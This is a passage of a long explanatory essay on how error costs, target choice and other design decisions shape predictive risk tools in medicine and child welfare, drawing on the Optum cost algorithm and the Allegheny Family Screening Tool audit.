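Accuracy gives false positives and false negatives the same weight. Flores and colleagues use the example of screening for prostate cancer, where treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Equal weighting means flagging men whose risk is above 50%. Because everyone who gets treatment risks the side effect, including the men who need it, this threshold amounts to treating erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death. Some men might accept that comparison, but researchers who report accuracy have not asked them. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for tools of this kind at two of them, a general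 machine-learning conference and one on fairness and accountability.

Accuracy can fall when a model's probabilities improve. After Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's tendency to underestimate risk, its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell markedly. More women, including some with benign tumours, now scored above 10%, and accuracy gives an unnecessary operation the same weight as a missed cancer.

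The AUC needs no threshold, and in the 1,000-person example it is 0.81 whichever of the three versions the users choose. The statistician David Hand showed, in a result that Flores and colleagues restate, that it still involves the costs of errors indirectly. For calibrated scores, ranking models by AUC is equivalent to ranking them by their average cost over a range of thresholds, and the model's own scores determine how much each threshold counts. In the example, 600 of the 1,000 people score 2%, so 60% of the weight goes to counting a miss as 49 times as bad as a false positive. Another 30% goes to a ratio of nine and 10% to a ratio of one and a half. A different model of the same people would produce different weights, even if nobody's opinion about the harms had changed.

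Van Calster and colleagues nevertheless argue that the AUC is not misleading, because it measures how well a model ranks people and was never meant to reflect the costs of errors. They are right when the AUC is used only to describe a model. But Hand's result matters when a team uses the AUC to choose between models, because two models can rank different parts of the population well, and the AUC does not show which model ranks well where the decisions are made.

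Net benefit puts the cost ratio into the measure openly. For n people and a threshold t,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The last factor is the cost of a false positive in units of true positives. At a threshold of 20% it is 1/4, so flagging 100 people in the example gives (40 − 60/4)/1,000 = 0.025. The tool is worth as much as one that finds 25 people per 1,000 and raises no false alarms. At 5% the factor is 1/19, and flagging 400 people gives (70 − 330/19)/1,000, or about 0.053.

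Those figures mean little until one compares them with what would happen without the tool.

| Policy | Net benefit at 20% | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Flag people above the threshold | 0.025 | 0.053 |
| Flag everyone | −0.148 | 0.034 |

Comparing a model with a policy of treating everyone can make a high net benefit less impressive. ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44 at the 10% threshold, but nearly half the women had malignant tumours, so performing advanced surgery on all of them would have had a net benefit of about 0.43. The model adds the difference, which is equivalent to finding about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no extra unnecessary surgery.

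Since people disagree about the threshold, researchers often plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, which is called a decision curve. Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis*, where they took the risk at which a patient would opt for treatment to show how that patient weighs the two errors. Flores and colleagues prefer to average a model's costs over the plausible range, which gives a single figure for comparing models. The Brier score, the average squared gap between score and outcome, is already an average of this kind, but it covers every threshold from 0 to 100% equally. Thresholds above 50% imply that a false positive is worse than a miss, and few cancer doctors would agree with that. Flores and colleagues therefore restrict the average to an interval that practitioners choose.

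Recent guidance mostly agrees that costs should be explicit. Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 measures by two tests in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the medical-journal version of their review. The first test is whether a measure's expected result is best when the predictions are the true probabilities. The second is whether the measure either leaves costs out or accounts for them properly. Seventeen measures pass both. They recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the scores of people with and without the outcome. Collins and colleagues also ask for discrimination, calibration and net benefit.

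There is less agreement on which measures to use. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline from March 2026, tells researchers to justify their measures by the clinical implications of each type of error. It also calls the F1 score particularly important for rare outcomes. That score combines the share of flagged people who have the outcome with the share of people with the outcome who are flagged. It is the only one of the 32 measures that fails both of the review's tests. It ignores true negatives, so a patient spared an unnecessary operation adds nothing to it. For tools that lead to treatment, the review has the better argument. Practice falls short of both documents. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and found little assessment of calibration or clinical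 utility.

### When the budget sets the threshold

The threshold formula assumes that users have room for everyone whose risk is above the threshold, but hospitals have a fixed number of beds and clinics a fixed number of appointments. Suppose that the staff in the 1,000-person example think a miss is as bad as 19 false positives but can see only 100 people. They will see the 100 with a 40% risk and turn away the 300 with a 10% risk. An outsider who inferred their values from the threshold they used would underestimate how bad they think a miss is, because the threshold was set by their limited capacity.

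A budget still involves a value judgement, since somebody decided how many appointments to fund. In the example, that decision means the service misses 30 more people with the outcome and avoids 270 false positives. The cap does simplify the choice between models. If every model must flag exactly 100 people, each additional true positive means one fewer false positive, so the same model is best however the two kinds of error are weighted.

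In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) gave weights to missed cases, false positives and differences between groups, found the threshold that those weights favoured, and raised it whenever it would flag more people than the service could handle. Across three datasets, this capacity limit determined the final threshold in over 80% of the configurations they tried. The percentage depends on how tight they made the limits, so it is not a forecast for real hospitals, but it suggests that a debate about ethical weights may change nothing if the capacity limit already determines the threshold. *Partial VOROS* (2025) proposes a cost-aware measure for such settings, which rules out any model that raises more alerts than staff can handle.

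The best number of people to flag can also differ from the number of places. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies services in which a flag only prompts people to ask for help. In its illustration, 60% of flagged people and 10% of the rest ask, so flagging the top 40 of 100 people produces 30 requests. If the service has 40 places, ten stay empty, and it should flag 60 people. If it has only ten places and fills them at random, it should flag 30, because requests from people further down the list would take places from those who need help more. Flagging 30 people instead of 40 makes little difference with these numbers, raising the average need of the people served from about 0.70 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

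The effects were larger in their simulation of a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which used data from eight New York hospitals. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit achievable with the best threshold. A model with an AUC of 0.806 outperformed one with an AUC of 0.826 by up to 22.8%, because it ranked patients better in the range where the hospital would use it. These are the largest differences in a simulation, but they suggest that a small advantage in AUC is a poor reason to choose a model.

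### Whose costs, and in what unit?

The same error can cost different amounts in different cases. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, earns 2% on a legitimate payment it approves, and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $5,000 payment if it is above about 2%, so a single threshold would be wrong for most payments.

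A hospital can't look up how much a patient would mind a side effect the way a bank can look up the size of a payment. Van Calster and colleagues note that the weight of each error may vary with the patient's characteristics and preferences, the health system and even the clinician. Of two people with a 10% risk, one who thinks a miss is as bad as 19 unnecessary treatments might reasonably want treatment, while one who thinks it is as bad as four might reasonably decline. A doctor who has the probability can ask each patient how they weigh the two errors.

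The people who set the costs of errors often don't bear them. Elkan discusses a cost matrix that came with a well-known set of German loan records. It assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 5 to lending to one who defaults, so the bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default exceeds one in six, or 17%. Elkan objects that a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant is, which is correct as an account of the bank's money. But a reliable applicant who is refused may lose the chance to start a business, and the matrix leaves out that loss. If that loss were three times the bank's own, the cost of a wrongful refusal would rise from 1 to 4 and the threshold from 17% to 44%. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an August 2026 guide for clinicians, includes among its questions about any new tool what happens when the model is wrong and who bears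 the consequences.

Some harms may not be measurable in a common unit. Someone might believe that no amount of prevented crime can offset the wrong of locking up a person who would not have reoffended. The only way to express this view in the formula is to set the threshold at 100%, and then no court would detain anyone because of a prediction. Medicine has no equivalent option, because a patient with a 10% risk is either treated or not, and either choice can be wrong. If doctors refused to compare the harms, the existing threshold would still determine whether the patient is treated.

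People do not always have to agree on an exact ratio, however. In the 1,000-person example, at any threshold between 2% and 40%, using the tool has a higher net benefit than flagging everyone or nobody. People who think a miss is as bad as two false positives, and people who think it is as bad as 40, can therefore agree that the tool is worth having. They would still disagree about whether it should flag the 300 people with a 10% risk, which it should do only if a miss is worse than nine false positives.

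## What should the tool predict?

Before users can apply a cost ratio to trade misses against false positives, somebody must decide what counts as a miss. Organisations usually begin with an aim, such as hiring good employees or finding patients who need help, and then have to turn it into an outcome that appears in their records.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a company that counts employees as good if they are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this target puts them at a disadvantage even when they do better in other respects. An employer hiring salespeople could instead predict annual sales, how well applicants work with others, or whether customers enjoy dealing with them. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues list these options in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*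 (2023) and point out that even lenders, whose target seems obvious, have to choose how many months of missed payments count as a default.

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) advises health organisations to write down two targets for every tool. The ideal target is what decision-makers most need to know, and the actual target is the variable the tool predicts. In the worked example, a hospital team calls its tool a "risk engine" but cannot say which variable it predicts. The developer's promotional materials show that it predicts next year's healthcare costs, but the team uses it to find patients whose health is likely to get worse.

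Testing the tool's accuracy would not have exposed the mismatch. Developers measure calibration and AUC by comparing scores with the actual target, so a tool can do perfectly on both and still predict the ideal target poorly. Ordinary inaccuracy differs from a wrong target because these tests can detect it. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, have the right target but perform worse on Black patients, and comparing their readings with true oxygen levels shows this.

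### The tool that predicted costs

The mismatch in the worked example comes from a real case. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes offer people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, organisations applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

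The tool used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors individually considered those above the 55th.

The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could check the scores against both spending and illness.

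| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The tool predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

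Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the gap. The researchers suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to travel to appointments or get away from work and children, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive.

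A tool that predicts costs accurately can still mislead about health. Suppose, to simplify, that each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending in one group and $1,500 in another. A perfect cost model would give the same score, $6,000, to a person with three illnesses in the first group and a person with four in the second. If $6,000 is the threshold for extra help, people in the second group have to be sicker to get it.

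Making the cost predictions fairer can make matters worse. In the same example, a model given only the number of illnesses might predict $7,000 for anyone with four, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. If developers correct this by adding each person's group as an input, the model will predict $8,000 and $6,000, and equally sick people from different groups will no longer have the same score. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, make the general point that better calibration on a biased proxy can introduce unfairness in the outcome that matters.

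### What a different target changed

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues measured the disparity by simulating its removal. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the disparity, but it is not a prediction of what a better tool would do, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the tool was meant to predict. It also never replaced a healthier White patient with a sicker White one.

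Another of the team's experiments is a better guide. They trained three new models that differed only in their target, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores on each. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
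| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The first three columns of figures show the share of each outcome that the selected patients accounted for. Those shares differ between the models by less than five percentage points, but the proportion of selected patients who are Black nearly doubles.

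Each target can be defended. The programmes exist partly to save money, which supports predicting total costs, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted costs. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care, which supports predicting avoidable costs instead. They prevent crises by managing chronic conditions, which supports predicting illness. More data on the same patients would not settle the choice, because it depends on what the programme is for. Choosing any of the three also assumes that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from extra care. If the programme helps moderately ill patients more, a different target would be better.

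### How the manufacturer responded

The manufacturer was Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. In a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company called the conclusions misleading. It noted that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost", and said that cost was only one of many things health systems should consider, along with the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

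The first point would be a good defence if hospitals had used the tool to forecast their budgets, but they used it to decide who should get help. Obermeyer and colleagues had tested the second point. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%. Doctors' judgement had therefore corrected only a small part of the disparity.

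The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the tool's target from future cost to an index that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The predictors and the training process stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the original target had caused most of the problem. The researchers described the change as a first step, and hoped to include the improvements in a future version of the tool.

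New York's financial and health authorities told UnitedHealth to either show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

By 2021, members of the research team had worked with dozens of healthcare providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues report that, in this work, tools with the wrong target were far more common than tools that had the right target but predicted it poorly for some groups. Their report is based on organisations they advised rather than a survey of the industry, but routine accuracy checks would not have revealed whether other organisations had the same problem.

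### Arrests and survival

The researchers could expose the problem with costs because the hospital also had records of illness. Nobody has a comparable record of crime, so tools for courts and police usually predict arrests or convictions. Coston (2026) explains in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* why re-arrest is a poor proxy for reoffending. Many crimes go undetected, enforcement is heavier in some places than others, and police are more likely to arrest members of some groups even when the groups commit crime at the same rate.

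Suppose two people each commit one similar offence after release, but police arrest 20% of offenders in one person's area and 40% in the other's. A perfectly calibrated tool will give them re-arrest risks of 20% and 40%. A police force can use those numbers to plan how many cells it needs. But a judge who reads them as a measure of danger will wrongly conclude that one person is twice as dangerous as the other, and later arrests will seem to confirm it.

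In cancer care, choosing what to predict can still be difficult even when the records are good. Overall survival measures the time until a patient dies, while recurrence-free survival measures the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Adding a drug to surgery might leave five-year overall survival at 80% but raise five-year recurrence-free survival from 60% to 70%. A tool that predicts only overall survival would then show no benefit from the drug. A patient who dreads the cancer coming back may still want it, while another may decide that the side effects are not worth it.

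Bak, Hartman and colleagues (2025) describe the choice of which outcome to predict as value-laden in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, because patients value outcomes differently. In their European project, they plan to predict several outcomes for each treatment, including side effects and sexual well-being, so that patients can weigh them. This works well when each patient makes their own decision. But a care programme with a fixed number of places has to rank everyone in a single order, so somebody must choose one outcome to predict or decide how to combine several.

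### How much does the choice among targets matter?

Watson-Daniels and colleagues developed a way to measure how much that decision affects individuals. Earlier researchers had studied model multiplicity, which is the existence of several models that are about equally accurate but treat individuals differently. The team extended the idea to models with different targets. With the three targets from the health study, the method works roughly as follows:

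1. Train a separate model for each target and put the predictions on a common scale.
2. Combine them into one score, *a* × total costs + *b* × avoidable costs + *c* × chronic conditions, where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1.
3. Select as many of the highest-scoring people as there are places.
4. For each person, search for one set of weights that would select them and another that would not.

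The "multi-target ambiguity" is the share of people whom some weights would select and others would not. On a synthetic version of the hospital's data, it was nearly 5%. When the team kept one target and switched only between models almost as accurate as the best one, the equivalent figures were about 1% to 2%. The choice of target mattered more than the choice between similar models. When the programme had places for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected kept their place whatever the weights. For the others, selection depended on a choice somebody had to make about the programme's aims.

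The team also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients. Those weights were 5% on total costs, 0% on avoidable costs and 95% on chronic conditions, which is close to using illness alone as the target.

The method does not determine which targets to include. Watson-Daniels and colleagues designed it for cases where several are reasonable and none is clearly best. They regard a decision that stays the same under every weighting as non-arbitrary, but this is reassuring only if the targets are well chosen. A court could compare arrests with convictions and find that the same people score highly on both, because both records depend on whom the police arrest. Users must also choose the common scale, and that choice can affect the results.

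### Testing for a forbidden target

Coston instead asks whether a tool predicts something it must not. This is a test of discriminant validity, a term from psychology for the requirement that a measure should not capture things it is not meant to. A depression questionnaire, for example, should not measure anxiety.

The analyst names one or more acceptable proxies and one forbidden outcome, and recalibrates the tool's scores separately for each. The test then compares the size of the errors. A tool passes if there is strong statistical evidence that it predicts the acceptable proxies better than the forbidden outcome. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

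Coston applied this test to a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed with gender as the forbidden outcome but failed with race. A version trained to hide information about race also failed.

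These failures are hard to interpret because 93% of the people in the data were White. After recalibration, even an uninformative score would give everyone a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Its average log loss would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so it would seem to predict race better. Recalibration does not stop differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison here, although it is meant to.

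The original model's AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the three measures of success. This supports Coston's concern about that model. The evidence against the version trained to hide race is much weaker, because its scores correlated less with race than with any measure of success.

Testing whether a tool predicts acceptable outcomes better than forbidden ones still requires analysts to decide which outcomes are acceptable and which are forbidden. Coston stresses that passing the test does not show that the acceptable outcome is a good proxy. A tool could predict re-arrest much better than it predicts race or age, and re-arrest would still be a poor measure of crime.

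The test also finds a wrong target only if somebody has thought to name it. An auditor who tested the health tool for race would have missed the main problem, which was that the tool predicted costs. To find that problem with this test, the auditor would have had to name illness as the acceptable outcome and high costs as the forbidden one, and anyone who knew to do that would already have doubted that cost was the right target.

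## Which other design choices change who is flagged?

After choosing a target, developers still have to decide which records to train on, which facts about each person to use, which finished model to keep, what to show users and how much to explain. The argument from inductive risk applies to all of these choices, but it does not show how much each one matters in practice. A choice might move thousands of people across the threshold or almost nobody.

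The evidence on this is unusually good for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to screen reports about children. Its makers published their variables and compared several models, and outsiders have audited the tool.

### Screening calls about children

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for people worried about a child. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse or severe neglect. For other reports, such as reports of truancy or a parent's drug use, a call screener decides whether to investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have had a score from the tool to help them make that decision.

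The score is based on the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), a report on the second version, explains that the first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The team dropped that target partly because a high score could reflect a custody dispute. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, also titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use in October 2026. It calls the outcome "harm", a looser description that has some support, since children on high-risk calls had 1.73 times the odds of hospital treatment for an injury. But the figure was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for others, so a high-risk label was a weaker sign of injury for Black children.

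The tool converts each child's predicted probability of removal into a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers 5% of the children in the test data. A score of 20 therefore means that a child's probability is in the top 5%, not that removal is 95% likely. About 55% of the test cases with that score ended in removal.

A call falls under the "high-risk protocol" if any child on it scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16. The software then selects an investigation by default, and a supervisor who disagrees must give written reasons. About 24% of calls in the makers' data met these criteria.

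In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published an audit of the version used in 2021. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* explains that the county supplied the model's weights, three months of live data and records very close to the original training data. The auditors retrained the model without certain variables and recalculated its results under different scoring rules. They are critical of such tools in general, but they mostly judged this one by its makers' own measures. The county did not respond to two requests for comment before publication.

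### Which records and which facts?

Vaithianathan and colleagues started with 82,211 records, each for one child named in one call between 2010 and 2014. They trained the model on the 45,801 records in which the county had investigated. The training data therefore covered only families whom earlier screeners had thought worth investigating, but the model scores every reported family. If screeners investigated some families on weak evidence and others only on strong evidence, the removal rates in the records will partly reflect that difference.

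The makers also divided the records into a training set and a test set. For the first version, they sometimes put siblings in different sets, so the model was tested on some families that were also in its training data. This made its reported AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 too high. The mistake changed no child's score, but it made the tool look better than it was to anyone deciding whether to adopt it.

The choice of input variables affected families more directly. In a footnote to their 2017 report, the makers called the threshold they had used to select variables for the first version "rather arbitrary" and said it was based on "trial and error". The ACLU points out that this threshold could have determined whether a family's mental-health diagnoses or past use of public benefits affected its chance of an investigation.

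The second version used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so gives many variables a weight of zero. It kept 126 of the 451 candidate variables. The selection depends on the size of the penalty, which the developers had to choose. They took the largest penalty that kept the AUC within one standard error of the best they had found. This is a reasonable way to keep a model simple, but it doesn't settle whether a teenager's criminal record should count against their family.

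The auditors tested this by removing all the data on juvenile probation, the supervision of young offenders. The AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. About 27% of calls about Black households involved someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other calls. The auditors counted a household as Black if the county had recorded anyone on the call as Black. Removing the data cut the share of affected families labelled high-risk by more than 10%.

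Some variables, once they apply to a family, apply permanently, whatever the parents do. One records whether a person has ever been in the county jail, even if the case ended without a conviction. It applied to 65% of calls about Black households and 40% of other calls. The model also has variables that can change over time, such as the number of months in jail during the past year, so its makers could have dropped the permanent ones and still kept some information about jail. Retraining the model without the "ever in" variables again gave an AUC of 0.737.

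The auditors found a similar problem with mental-health services. When two people's records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used these services, that use added between zero and three points to the score. Three points are enough to move a child from 15 to 18, where the high-risk range starts. The records include only people who used public services, so a parent with a private therapist would not have had the extra points.

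A variable can matter a great deal to the few people it concerns without much changing the ranking of everyone else, so the small changes in AUC do not show that these variables had no effect. Other variables carry some of the same information, so removing these is unlikely to make recommendations much more equal. Among calls that named at least five people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Removing the "ever in" variables narrowed this gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

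### When accuracy cannot choose the model

Vaithianathan and colleagues compared LASSO with two more complex methods, random forest and XGBoost, which combine the results of hundreds of decision trees. They also tried an ordinary logistic regression, but its low accuracy (an AUC of 0.64) was a good reason to reject it. The other three methods were too similar in accuracy to choose between them on that basis.

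| Model | AUC | Calls flagged as high-risk | Share of flagged calls followed by removal | Share of all calls with a removal that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.760 | 23.8% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| Random forest | 0.763 | 25.1% | 47.6% | 56.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.758 | 26.2% | 46.2% | 57.4% |

For every 1,000 calls, XGBoost flags about 24 more than LASSO. About eight of the extra calls would be followed by a removal and 16 would not. XGBoost is therefore better only if missing a child whom a judge would later remove is worse than two unnecessary investigations. XGBoost has the lowest AUC of the three models, so a team that chose by AUC alone would have rejected it regardless of how it weighed these two errors.

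This is an example of model multiplicity. The makers note that the models give high scores to different families, so the totals in the table can hide much of the disagreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each flag 240 calls out of 1,000, 114 of them correctly, but only 200 of the flagged calls are the same. The models are equally accurate, yet for 80 families, being flagged depends on which model the county buys.

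The makers chose LASSO partly because a list of weights is easier to install and check than hundreds of linked trees. A software fault gave screeners some wrong scores during the tool's first year, and such faults are harder to find in a complex model, so ease of checking matters.

They also wanted the tool to work equally well for Black children and others. With LASSO, flagged Black children were 3.1 times as likely to be removed as unflagged Black children, and the ratio for other children was 3.2. XGBoost's ratios were further apart, at 2.5 and 3.3. But XGBoost did better on another fairness measure, the share of flagged children who were Black, which was 35.2% with XGBoost and 36.8% with LASSO. The makers' good reasons for preferring LASSO therefore included a judgement about which kind of equality matters.

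The ACLU concludes that whether to use juvenile probation data is "fundamentally a policy choice", because models with and without the data are about equally accurate. That seems right, since an AUC difference of 0.002 gives a county little reason to include or exclude the data. The county might decide that a childhood offence should not count against a family years later, or that it should use every fact that could help protect a child.

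Some multiplicity comes from chance rather than a deliberate choice. Many training methods use random numbers, for example to set a model's starting weights, so running the same program twice can produce two different models. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes two studies of this effect. Ganesh and colleagues found that group fairness measures varied substantially between training runs, and Cooper and colleagues showed that a model can look fair by such measures even when its decisions about individuals are arbitrary. When a person is flagged in one run but not in another, the result depends largely on chance. Developers can reduce the problem by averaging the results of many runs, but they have to check for it first.

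### One score for a whole family

The model estimates a separate probability for each child, but the screener sees only one result for the call, based on the highest score among the children. The ACLU imagines a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The county's rule labels the whole family high-risk because of the 15-year-old's score, even though the caller was worried about the five-year-old.

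Taking the highest score among a family's children flags many more families than expected from the scale. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of children, but about 24% of calls met the high-risk rule. If each child had an independent 15% chance of a score that high, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of at least one. Siblings' scores are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but the chance still rises with each child.

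This choice also affected racial groups differently. The auditors found similar proportions of Black and other children at every individual score except 1 and 20. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households counted as high-risk, compared with 20% of others. The number of children did not explain the gap, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

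The county scores every child on a call because its staff must assess them all, under a policy older than the tool. The county's documents also describe the labelling of one child as the alleged victim as "somewhat arbitrary", and using only that child's score could miss a sibling in more danger. The ACLU replies that the policy does not determine what the screener should see. The screen could show all three scores, so the screener could see that the risk mainly concerned the teenager. This is a good reply, although a screener handling dozens of calls would need more time to read all the scores.

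The developers tested the tool's accuracy one child at a time. When the auditors tested it in ways closer to its actual use, with one result per household, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial differences.

How a score is displayed can matter as much as the score itself. In Allegheny, the screener sees a label instead of a number for a high-risk call, and investigation becomes the default. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study their response to numeric scores. Caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or low ones, but they rarely changed their decisions to match. A design choice that raises a child's score from 9 to 11 may therefore have no effect, while one that raises it from 17 to 18 in Allegheny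 makes investigation the default.

The default does not determine the decision in every case. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) cites a study which found that, in the early period, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the investigations that the tool's rule required. Another study used the software fault as a natural experiment. Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the wrong ones on their screens, so the screeners were evidently using other information.

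The county has also changed its rules without needing a new model. In 2019 the "low-risk protocol", which recommends no investigation, covered calls in which every child scored 10 or less and was at least 12 years old. By 2024 the maximum score had risen to 12 and the minimum age had fallen to seven.

### Who can see what went into a score?

The makers published a list of the tool's variables and offered the weights on request, which helped make the audit possible. Many companies disclose less. But the county's 2024 summary describes interviews with screeners who used the tool without knowing which data it used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different information to try to find out.

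Some screeners disregarded a high score if they thought it was mainly due to a family's poverty, which can affect who is investigated. The ACLU cites a study in which screeners' decisions produced a smaller racial gap in investigations than strictly following the tool would have. But screeners had to guess the cause of each score, and a wrong guess could lead them to dismiss a real danger. Families had even less information, and many did not know that the tool existed, so they could not point out errors in their records.

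Showing everyone more detail would have a drawback too, because the records include jail terms and psychiatric care. *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017), a review the county commissioned, recommended giving scores only to trained people who need them to protect children. The county does not show scores to the investigators who later visit the family, so a high score cannot prejudice the investigation. A screener could still see which facts raised a score without anyone else seeing them.

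### The case for the most accurate tool

Dare and Gambrill judged the tool ethically appropriate if the county provided trained staff, enough funding, continued monitoring, and help for families that was supportive rather than punitive. Their main argument was that screeners already made these decisions and would go on making mistakes without the tool, and that predictive models made fewer mistakes. They saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure", because errors either stigmatise families or leave children without protection.

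Dare and Gambrill knew that the records might contain racial bias, and compared the tool with predictive policing. If police stop young Black men too often, a model trained on those stops will recommend more such stops. They thought the county's tool was different because a high score leads to a visit, which can reveal that the family's risk is lower than the records suggest. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on families experiencing the visit as help. The county's summary describes discussion groups in which parents and social workers saw such tools as widening surveillance.

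Their argument from accuracy is strong against a clearly worse alternative, such as the logistic regression with an AUC of 0.64, but much weaker when several models are about equally accurate. Taken literally, it would require the county to keep the juvenile probation data to gain 0.002 in AUC, whatever the effect on the families. Choosing the model with the "fewest errors" also means treating all errors as equally bad, which matters because XGBoost leads to extra investigations.

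Better evidence for the county comes from what happened after it introduced the tool. It commissioned an independent evaluation from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince at Stanford University. According to the county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), they compared about 20,000 children reported in 2019–2021 with about 31,000 reported before the tool. Investigations became less common for children with low scores and more common for those with high scores, and the overall investigation rate rose by two percentage points.

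The gap between Black and White children in the rate of investigation fell by 32%, although this was not statistically significant. Using a different method, Rittenhouse and colleagues found a statistically significant fall of 46%, and a fall from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk calls. County policies changed and the pandemic began during the same years, so the tool may not have caused all of the reduction.

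These results are compatible with the audit, because the tool's rule can label Black households high-risk more often than others and still lead to a smaller gap than screeners produced on their own. The evaluations are evidence against replacing the tool with unaided judgement. But they compared the whole system with what came before, so they do not justify each design choice. They did not test a version that showed a score for each child or left out juvenile records, and such a version might have reduced the gap further.

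### Changing many choices at once

The audit changed a few choices in one tool, while *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) tested 61,440 combinations of nine choices. It adapted multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that runs an analysis under every combination of choices researchers could reasonably have made. The models used US census data to predict which people under 65 with low incomes had public health insurance. The choices included whether to use race and sex as inputs, how to group ages and incomes, which learning method to use, and where to set the threshold.

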